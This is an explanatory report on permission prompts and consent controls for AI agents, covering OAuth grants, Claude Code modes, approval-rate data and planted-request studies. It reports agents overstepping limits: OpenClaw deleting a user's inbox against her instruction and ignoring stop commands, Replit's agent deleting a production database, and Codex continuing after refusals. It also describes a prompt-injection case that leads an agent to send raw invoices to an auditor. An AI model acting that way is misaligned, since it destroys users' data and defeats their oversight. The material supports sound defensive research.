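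Participants chose "always" for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. They withheld Social Security numbers in 46% of cases, even though the task needed them. Older participants gave permanent permission less often, and people more familiar with AI shared more readily.

Participants were worse at refusing excessive requests, and 97% shared something unnecessary at least once. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed it was needed, and more than a third of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary. Wu and colleagues infer that many people believe the agent about what it needs, even when it is wrong.

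The researchers then used a language model to predict the choices from each person's background and earlier answers and from the answers of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, but the test counted only "always" and "never" answers, and 5,244 of the 7,563 were "always", so a program that allowed everything would have scored 69%. Without any of the person's earlier answers, the model scored slightly less than that, at 66.9%. With one to four earlier answers, it scored 77.7%.

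Even at 85.1%, the model would have allowed about 15% of the requests that people had refused. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it answered only if it was confident, but it then left about three-quarters of the requests to the user. These scores also measure agreement with the user, not whether sharing was wise, so an assistant that learned from someone who overshares would probably overshare too.

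### The "Allow All" grant at Vercel

In April 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, disclosed that an attacker had entered some of its internal systems. Vercel (2026) traces the incident to a compromise of Context.ai, a small AI tool that one of its employees used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, moved from there to their Vercel account, and read settings that a limited number of customers had stored with Vercel. These settings can include passwords and access keys, so Vercel advised the affected customers to replace their credentials immediately.

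Vercel does not specify what the employee had approved. Context AI, whose product let AI agents act in users' other applications, says in its *Security Update* (2026) that an intruder in its systems had probably obtained some users' OAuth tokens. It adds that at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's own settings appear to have permitted this. Context AI has an interest in drawing attention to those settings, and neither company explains how much harm a narrower grant would have prevented.

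Neither statement lists an agent's choice of action as a cause. The employee approved one company's software, and a stranger used the access. A consent screen can't show how well an app's maker will protect its tokens, but the permissions a user approves there determine what a thief can do with a stolen token. This is a reason to refuse broad access even to a trusted company.

### What the screens are still good for

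The consent screen is still useful despite these findings. It names the software and lets the user refuse before the software gets access. The grant also leaves a record, so the user can later revoke access and an administrator can find or block the app.

Vercel published the identifier of Context AI's OAuth app and urged Google Workspace administrators to check whether anyone in their organisations had used it. Administrators could check because each OAuth grant belongs to a registered application. If employees had given the tool their passwords instead, administrators would have had no grant to look for.

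There is some evidence, though weaker, that people use their chance to refuse. In Egelman's study, 15% refused, and a fifth of the laboratory participants in the Android study had cancelled an installation. Felt and colleagues suggest that the minority who pay attention could protect other users by warning them in reviews. That might work for a popular agent with public reviews, but it is unlikely to help with a tool that a few people at one company are trying out.

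Being able to withdraw an app's access helps mainly when something prompts people to consider it. Google says that users can always review or change a linked app's access, but most participants in Balash and colleagues' study rarely or never did. After the researchers showed them which apps had access, 43% of those with third-party apps said they wanted to remove at least one. The researchers did not check whether people followed through, but the result suggests that a yearly reminder would achieve more than another link at the bottom of the consent screen.

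Blocking by administrators is the most promising of these uses because it doesn't depend on every employee reading the consent screen carefully. But it depends on the organisation's settings, and Vercel's appear to have allowed the broad grant. Blocking also applies to the whole application, so it can't separate an approved agent's helpful replies from its harmful ones.

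## What a permission prompt asks the user to judge

Blocking an application stops everything it does, whereas a permission prompt lets the user refuse a single action. That protects the user only if the action triggers a prompt and the prompt contains the information they need to judge the action.

### From a prompt for every action to none

Users can usually choose how often an agent asks. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, covers most of the options in use. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The looser "accept edits" mode lets it change files in the project folder without asking. It also lets the agent run common file commands there, including the delete command, which a user might not guess from the mode's name.

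Some prompts let the user approve more than the action in question. "Allow for this session" lets similar actions through until the session ends, and "always allow" lets them through indefinitely. An allow rule is the same kind of decision saved in the settings. A rule for "npm test", for example, lets the agent run a project's tests without a prompt. Rules can also force a prompt or forbid an action, and in Claude Code a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode.

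Plan approval moves the user's decision to the start of the job. The agent studies the task without editing the source files, then presents a plan. In Claude Code, the user can approve the plan and review each edit, approve it and leave later actions to an automated reviewer, or send the agent back to planning. This choice determines both what the agent should do and how often it will ask for approval. The user sees the whole job at once, but the agent may later read a file or message that changes what it does.

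An agent that runs without prompts may be tightly restricted or almost unrestricted. One Claude Code mode denies every action that would have needed a prompt, which suits unattended jobs. Another runs nearly everything immediately, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments. Auto mode is between the two, with a second model reviewing actions in the user's place. Current versions start in auto mode by default in a terminal or VS Code, so new users may see few prompts without having chosen that.

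### How common each control is

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked. Sixteen had scope settings, which are limits such as permitted folders or network addresses, not OAuth token scopes. Fourteen accepted written policies, ranging from plain-language instructions to formal rules. On average, each system had about two of these three controls.

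Wang and colleagues take this agreement among companies as evidence that human participation is more reliable than automated checking. The counts are weak evidence for that, because they show which controls companies chose to ship, not how much harm each one prevented. The researchers also call current human participation "broken", and say that one request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts. They found no product that used a model to check actions against the user's intent. Claude Code's auto mode now does something very close to that by default, blocking actions that go beyond the user's request.

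The paper's warning about drift has held up better. Each time a user chooses "always allow", the agent is permitted to do more, and Wang and colleagues found only two systems with any way to narrow those permissions again. They attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to overly broad settings, which gave a development task write access to the live system.

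### Five agents in use

Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents between late May and early June 2026 to see what their permission controls did in practice. They set up new accounts, connected a test Gmail account or a local folder where the product allowed it, and asked each agent to do simple tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They then repeated the tasks under each setting and tried to withdraw the agent's access.

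| Agent | Control offered to the user | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | It created an email draft under "Needs approval" without a prompt |
| Claude Cowork, on the desktop | Prompts for access to a folder | A session kept its access for good, even when reopened later |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A prompt for every action that a permission covered | No way to approve actions in advance |
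| ChatGPT, agent mode | None for its remote browser | It used Gmail without asking |
| Codex, on the desktop | Prompts by default, with optional automated review | Automated review covered every tool in the session or none |

The Claude result matters most to someone relying on prompts, because the user had chosen a setting that appeared to guarantee one, and the only stricter setting blocked the tool altogether. The record of the tool call nevertheless stated that it needed no approval, and Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July 2026. When they asked the chatbot why, it answered that their request had implied permission. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one may well be right, since they had asked for a draft. An unsent draft also does little harm.

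Approval prompts can differ between modes of the same product. ChatGPT users had to approve every Gmail action in chat mode, but would have lost that protection on switching to agent mode, where the agent worked through a browser. Both companies change their products often, so these results describe early summer 2026 and may not apply to current versions.

### An enforced prompt and a request to ask first

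Many users try to get the same protection by telling the agent to check with them first. With an enforced prompt, the application intercepts the call, and the model cannot proceed until the user answers. A written request is only text that the model reads along with the rest of the conversation, so whether the agent stops to ask depends on the model's output.

In February 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted much of an inbox belonging to Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts. She had told the agent to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting them anyway. A screenshot shows her telling it to stop three times in three minutes while it continued to run commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

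Yue said the instruction had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software condenses the earlier conversation to fit the limited amount of text a model can process. The condensed version no longer contained her instruction, she said. She called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Her explanation covers why the instruction was lost but not why the agent ignored the new messages. Neither account includes an independent investigation.

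Yan (2026) cites the incident in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* to show that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced limit. An enforced prompt before each deletion would have appeared whether or not the instruction survived compaction. Anthropic warns of the same risk in Claude Code, whose automated reviewer treats "don't push" as a reason to block the agent from uploading code. The software does not store the instruction as a rule, and compaction can remove it. Anthropic advises users who want "a hard guarantee" to add a rule that forbids the action.

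This distinction also makes the count of written policies less informative. Many products let users keep standing instructions in a text file that the model reads. Wang and colleagues object that compliance then depends on the model itself, which they compare to asking the agent "to promise to behave". Some of the 14 systems with written policies may therefore let users state limits without enforcing them.

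A user can test a setting as Michael and Roesner did, by connecting an empty account, requesting a harmless action and watching for the prompt. A successful test of a written instruction is much weaker evidence that it will work again. Yue had tested such an instruction, and it worked because the inbox was small.

### The effect of the action

When a prompt appears, the user has to work out what will happen if they approve. This is easy for some requests, such as a call that adds a label, which specifies the report and the label, or a file edit, which contains the new text. It can be harder for a command, which may show much less of what it will do.

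Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, imagine a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make". Make is a common build tool, and a project file called the Makefile defines what "clean" does. It might delete a folder of build files, which the next build recreates, or it might delete the source code and the repository's history. The user would see the same command in either case.

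To check a command before answering, a careful user would have to read the Makefile, any script it runs, and any further scripts those run, which would turn each prompt into a small code review. The same paper describes a script whose name suggests a routine check of a project's dependencies, the outside software it relies on. The script read a file of secret credentials and tried to open network connections. The paper proposes running each command in a sandbox first and judging its observed effects.

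"Always allow" makes this problem worse. A user who chooses it for "make clean" approves the command by name, so if someone later changes the Makefile, the new version will run without a prompt. As a partial safeguard, when a session enters auto mode, Anthropic's software suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as a rule covering every command that starts with "python".

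Requests to online services can also have effects that are not obvious from their text. On some projects, a short comment on a code host tells a bot to put a new version of the product online. A user who didn't know about the bot couldn't learn this from a prompt that displayed only the comment. By default, Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks comments that act as commands to other software. Users can't rely on tool names either because, as Yan points out, no central authority verifies whether the names and descriptions of MCP tools fully describe their effects.

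### The history and the user's own limit

A request can also look harmless but be harmful because of something the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note containing a prompt injection and copies the raw invoice rows into "report.csv". It then asks permission to send that file to the auditor.

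Everything in the request looks right, because the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file's name is ordinary. Only the file's origin reveals the problem. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer must connect the request with earlier steps to recognise it. A transfer to a forbidden recipient would be a local violation, which a reviewer can see from the request alone.

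Even if the user knew where the file came from, they would also have to remember asking for totals only, perhaps an hour and many prompts earlier. Without that limit, sending an auditor the full invoices would be normal.

The service that receives a call usually has no access to the user's task, but the agent's application has the user's instruction and a record of the earlier calls, and could show the user both. Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the original restriction word for word, so that the user doesn't have to judge the request from memory. They also recommend displaying the actual tool, file and recipient as recorded by trusted software, because the agent's description could be wrong. An approval is useful only if the action that then runs is the one the user approved.

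### Four versions of the same prompt

Hossain and colleagues built a prompt called the Cumulative Consent Ledger on these principles. Trusted software records each tool call and tracks which files the agent made from which others. If a file contains material from several sources, the ledger records all of them, even when it can't tell how much the agent copied. Before a consequential action, the user sees their original instruction, the exact action, and a statement of its combined effect with the earlier steps. In the invoice case, the user reads that the agent built the attachment from raw rows and would now send it to the auditor. The user can open the records behind the statement. The prompt does not call the action a violation, so the decision remains with the user.

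The researchers tested the ledger against three simpler prompts with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of the four versions and made 12 decisions about email, documents or purchasing, 960 in all. Half the requests were harmful.

| Contents of the prompt | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Correct answers on comprehension | Median time per decision |
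|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with the exact tool inputs | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Inputs, original instruction and full log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger, with the same facts linked and their effect stated | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

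Volunteers approved more than half of the harmful requests when they saw the plainest prompt. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The third version added both the original instruction, which reminded people of their limit, and the log, which showed them the history, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

The evidence that organising the same facts into a ledger helps is weaker. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes zero. The researchers did not preregister their analyses (publicly commit to them before seeing the data), and they describe the results as exploratory. The clearest gain was in speed, with decisions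 taking about five seconds less than with the log.

The ledger was no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, though these were some of the cases where volunteers most needed help. They approved seven of 30 such harmful requests with either one. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a file that passed through several others.

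More detailed prompts take longer to answer, and the time adds up. Thirty prompts would take about eight minutes at the plainest version's median time and nearly 17 minutes at the ledger's. Volunteers also rated both detailed versions as markedly more demanding. They refused 14.2% of legitimate requests with the ledger, up from 8.3% with the plainest prompt. If ten requests in every thousand were harmful, and people behaved as they did in the study, the ledger would stop about three more harmful requests than the plainest prompt and lead people to refuse nearly 60 more legitimate ones. People would probably behave differently, though, because those who rarely see a harmful request tend to stop looking for one. The ledger is therefore a poor choice for ordinary requests, but it could be a good one for requests to send customer data outside the company.

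The volunteers always saw correct statements of the effect, but a real ledger would have to produce those statements itself, so the researchers tested the ledger's software separately on 120 harmful actions. It flagged 107, missed seven and lacked the evidence to decide on six. When the researchers withheld part of the record of the agent's actions, the software flagged 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69 with the full record. A user who trusted a reassuring but incomplete summary could be worse off than one who had to read the log.

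They also let the software block actions without human review. In tests with two small open models, this cut successful harmful runs from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. These were scripted attacks on small models, so the exact rates may not carry over to commercial agents. Still, the results support the researchers' suggestion that software should block clear violations and leave people to judge the cases where it lacks evidence.

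### When to interrupt

Hossain and colleagues varied what people saw at each decision but kept the timing fixed. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied the timing instead, aiming to save users time. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result was wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step had little appeal either. One participant said of it, "I'd rather do it myself".

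The best schedule for checking the agent's work depends on how often the agent fails. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, and one error spoils everything after it, ten steps in a row will all be right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). For each possible moment for the next check, the researchers' model calculates the expected time to finish the task. This includes the check itself, the remaining work if all is well, and the time to find and redo an error at each point where one might have occurred, weighted by its probability. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest total time.

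One study compared a schedule of intermediate checks with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people from a university community supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. Almost all the benefit came from catching early errors. Task time fell by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle of a task, but rose by 4.5% for late errors.

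These figures are weak evidence about asking before every action, because participants did not try that. They also depend on quite unreliable agents. The simulated agents had an 87.5% to 93% chance of getting each step right, so they would complete only about one task in three without a mistake. With a more accurate agent, the same model would schedule fewer checks. Users were poor judges of when to check, since many considered the shopping task trivial although agents often failed at it.

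A schedule that saves time may still be unsafe. Zhou and colleagues measure an error by the time needed to find it and redo the work, which makes sense for a wrong item in a shopping basket but not for an email that has already reached the auditor, because the user can't undo it. They acknowledge this limit and suggest that future systems might require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

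For the developer, this could mean reviewing different actions at different points in the same job. If the agent has to label 200 bug reports, the developer can check the first few to catch a misunderstanding early, and can remove any wrong labels later. A public comment that quotes a customer's email needs a prompt before the agent posts it, because other people may copy the text before anyone deletes it.

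## How people answer permission prompts in daily use

People who use an agent at work approve nearly everything it asks to do. They are trying to get something else done, whereas volunteers in a study of prompts know they are there to judge requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts in the company's coding agent. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when the agent presented a plan for a whole job, users rejected it 39% of the time.

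The main strength of these figures is that they don't depend on what people remember. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that the 93% comes from telemetry, usage data that software sends to its maker, and that users pay less attention to each prompt as approvals accumulate. In August the company took the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it conceded that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It was about to make an automated reviewer the default in place of those prompts, so it had a reason to stress how little protection they gave.

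### Four users with the same approval rate

An approval rate depends on how often the agent asks for something harmful as well as on how carefully the user reads. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate (the share of harmful requests the user blocks) and *f* the false-denial rate (the share of legitimate requests the user blocks). Then:

denial rate = *hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*

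The term *hc* covers harmful requests that the user refuses, and (1 − *h*)*f* covers legitimate ones. The approval rate is whatever remains. Four imaginary users, who each see 1,000 requests and refuse 30, all have an approval rate of 97%:

| Harmful requests among 1,000 | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Catch rate | False-denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
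| 30 | 0 | 30 | 0% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 29 | 100% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 0% | 3.0% |

If 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a user who approves 97% of all requests may have refused every harmful one or none of them. The approval rate can still limit the share of harmful requests a user could have caught, because the harmful requests they refused can't outnumber all their refusals. If 10% of requests were harmful, a user who approved 97% could have caught at most 30% of the harmful ones. If 3% or fewer were harmful, the user could have caught them all, so the approval rate sets no limit.

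Harmful requests are probably rare in ordinary coding work. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who goes from rejecting every harmful request to approving every one raises the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points, provided they treat legitimate requests as before. The approval rate then mostly measures how often people reject legitimate requests.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason, which 65% selected, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Developers also stepped in because the agent's approach was wrong or overcomplicated (54%) or because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Stepping in can mean more than refusing a prompt, but the answers suggest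 that many refusals are about the direction of the work.

The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals fell by more than half, but users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer proposals they disliked. The people who refused most often may also have switched to another mode and stopped seeing prompts.

The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users don't agree to everything the agent proposes, but it is weaker evidence that they neglect the other prompts. Users see a plan while they are still thinking about what they want, and sending it back for changes takes little effort. Once they have accepted a plan, they could reasonably have far fewer objections to the commands that carry it out. To measure how often users catch harmful requests, researchers need requests that they know to be harmful, such as those Anthropic planted in an experiment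 with 1,053 paid testers.

### Prompts that users have switched off

The approval rate also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written at least one allow rule for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. About 5% let the agent run any shell command. Another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node, which runs whatever code it is given. Anthropic considers these rules equivalent in practice to allowing everything. If both figures are shares of all active users, as their sum suggests, nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

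About 62% of users had either bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The 62% probably overstates the habit, because it groups people who clicked "don't ask again" once with people who never see a prompt. The 25% is more telling, because in those sessions the agent began work with nobody approving its actions.

An approval rate can be much higher than the share of commands the user reviews. Suppose an agent runs 250 commands in a week, and a rule automatically allows the 150 that run Python. The user sees prompts for the other 100 and approves 97. The approval rate is 97%, but the user had a chance to refuse only 40% of the commands. The 150 that ran without a prompt include some of the hardest to predict.

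In its March article, Anthropic says that many users set up such blanket rules for convenience. The rules can affect online accounts as well as local files, because a script that runs without a prompt may be able to use logins left on the computer. The user may not have written the rules. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that a team can keep its permission settings with its code and share them with every developer in the organisation.

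Most of these figures date from before auto mode became Claude Code's default, so they describe people who were still answering prompts or had turned them off.

### Reading, skimming and approving by default

Usage records count clicks but don't show how closely people read permission requests, so researchers have to ask them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. These respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, 20.6% approved them by default, 31.8% checked which file the request named, and 25.2% focused on the command or title.

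People may also overestimate how much attention they pay. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read the requests carefully. Some may count a glance at the file name as close attention.

Skimming can still be a sensible way to divide limited attention. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive. They said they question such requests and prefer to do any justified deletion themselves. Reading selectively works when a dangerous request looks dangerous, but it offers less protection against a familiar build command whose effects are hidden in another file.

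Even people who read requests selectively read less carefully under time pressure. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish, and a third said they would read nothing if they had to deliver in three hours. The interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that the same person may review requests carefully one day and hardly at all another.

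Respondents described much firmer limits when they considered what an agent should ever be allowed to reach. Most said they would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or to email and other personal information (58.9%). Someone who already knows they would refuse such access can leave their mailbox unconnected instead of relying on themselves to refuse each request later.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

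In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked their 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. About 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet, outside APIs or connected tools. That last category is the closest to an agent's use of a mailbox or code host through a user's grant.

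The 64% includes developers who read six kinds of request closely and approve the seventh without close review, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of developers approve everything without looking. Wu and colleagues treat approving without close review as a habit and not a mistake, because it can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions. They didn't ask about allow rules, so the survey can't show how many actions never reached the developer for approval.

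More surprisingly, of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

In a code review, the developer sees a finished change line by line and can return to it later. To answer a permission prompt, the developer has to predict what an action will do, often in the middle of other work. The action may also leave no trace in the code, for example if an agent reads a file of passwords while fixing a bug.

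Developers who inspected diffs (displays of exactly which lines changed) approved consequential actions without close review less often than other developers did. This held for four kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to customers' data. Diffs may give people something concrete to check, but it's also possible that cautious people tend both to inspect diffs and to read prompts. Only 20% of the developers kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them, so most of the others would have trouble finding a careless approval afterwards.

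### Knowing about incidents

In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of problems with agents tended to review agents' actions less closely. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none.

Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had been recruited. The odds of approving without close review were still 2.76 times as high among those who knew of incidents, with a 95% interval from 1.32 to 5.78. A survey at one point in time can't show that knowing of incidents makes people careless. Developers who approve without close review may run into more trouble, and so have more incidents to report.

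The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely when a prompt did appear, and they didn't report using more safeguards to compensate.

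One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees did say that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious. Wu and colleagues found that more worried developers were more likely to take some precautions, such as removing sensitive details before giving text to an agent. But worry was not associated with using safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. There is therefore little evidence that warning staff about incidents will make them read prompts more closely.

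### Habituation

Habituation, a concept much older than AI agents, explains the decline in attention. People respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Security researchers studied this in computer warnings, which most users had dismissed many times without harm. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, Anderson and colleagues found that people habituated less to warnings whose appearance kept changing. Lisanne Bainbridge described a related difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. The less often an automatic system fails, the less practice its supervisors get at catching the failures that remain.

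Agent prompts fit this history closely, since users see many similar requests and approving them usually does no harm. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher, because people may not notice or admit the change. One interviewee recalled worrying about permissions at first, but said that after seeing the same kinds of request again and again, "I stopped caring."

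Habituation barely changes the approval rate when harmful requests are rare, but it makes past approvals a less reliable guide to what people want. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that software should not treat it as a lasting preference. This is a problem for any agent that learns which actions to allow from a user's clicks, because it would learn most from the prompts the user had stopped reading.

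### Reports of damaged files

Neither the usage figures nor the surveys connect a particular approval to harm. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, come closer by examining 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents misused their access to files. Most of the reports came from GitHub issues. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 described a demonstrated attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated effect.

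The researchers assigned each report one or more causes. Problems with user review were a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, a setting often called "YOLO mode". In 31, a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information to judge the action. A few reports fell into both groups. The model itself was a cause in 168 reports, and failures of the surrounding software, such as filters that missed a harmful command, were a cause in 218.

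Missing prompts therefore contributed to more than twice as many reports as uninformative prompts did, so the settings data is at least as worrying as the 97% figure. The two problems are connected, however. Zhong and colleagues say that users accepted the risk of running without prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

A setting changed for one task can also stay changed after the task is done. A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The protection was still off when the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

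These counts do not measure the risk of running without prompts, because people seldom post a report when an unattended agent finishes its work safely, and nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from. The reports also cover 13 products that changed quickly over the two years. Still, among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

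### Letting the agent run and interrupting it

A more favourable explanation for the disappearing prompts is that experienced users have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026), using records from millions of Claude Code sessions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

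Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The surveys offer some support. In Wu and colleagues' study, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and in Salerno and colleagues' study, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents.

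More interruptions don't necessarily mean better protection, because an agent that runs without prompts gives its user more occasions to interrupt, and many interruptions probably correct a misunderstood task. Two other results from Salerno and colleagues' survey also raise doubts about oversight: 40.2% of respondents said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 42.1% said they sometimes skimmed or skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

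Refusing or redirecting an agent may also constrain it less than the user expects. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees was debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and turned down several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an alternative that respected the limits they had tried to set. The researchers suggest that software should let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach, such as anything that requires a password.

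Interrupting also depends on noticing the problem in time. In 68% of the file-damage reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, so users often had no sign from it that anything was wrong. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where this was known, but by then it had already happened. That may be soon enough if the user can reverse an edit, but the user can only replace a leaked password, which someone may already have used.

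## Testing whether reviewers catch a harmful request

Nobody has a list of the harmful requests that come up in everyday use, so researchers measure catch rates by planting harmful requests and recording how many people catch. In the tests below, people caught between 14% and 66% of them. The lowest rate comes from the test that most resembles ordinary work with a coding agent.

### How a planted-request test works

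The tester writes a request that is clearly wrong for the task and places it among ordinary ones. The participant sees it in the usual approval prompt. The software logs the participant's answer and discards the planted request even if the participant approved it, so a mistake does no damage.

A reviewer who refuses everything catches every harmful request, so a useful test also records the false-denial rate, the share of safe requests refused, for the same people under the same conditions. Hossain and colleagues paired the two measures for this reason when they compared prompt designs. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a timed browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

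The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as harmful. Most people would agree that a command that wipes a disk is harmful, but fewer would say the same of an agent adding $12 of travel insurance nobody asked for. A test full of requests like the insurance one may produce a low catch rate even if participants read every word, because they may not consider the requests harmful.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

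For the experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study, in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

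Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.6% to 15.8%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This looks like the habituation that surveys of developers describe, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people early and late in a session. The comparison is fair if the software chose at random when to show the command, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the software chose, or how many testers had passed 50 prompts. People who answer that many prompts may also be the ones who click fastest.

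The 13.6% is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused ordinary requests. If they refused 3% of them, as Claude Code's users do in daily work, they would have refused the dangerous command more than four times as often as a harmless one, so at least some of them were reading the prompts. If they refused 13.6% of ordinary requests too, their answers would show no ability to tell the two apart. The article also gives no false-denial rate for the automated reviewer on this test, although Anthropic had published a rate of 0.4% for real traffic, which Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) quote in *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

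Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, as it did in its usage figures. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which makes the result somewhat more credible, but Anthropic designed the comparison and chose what to report.

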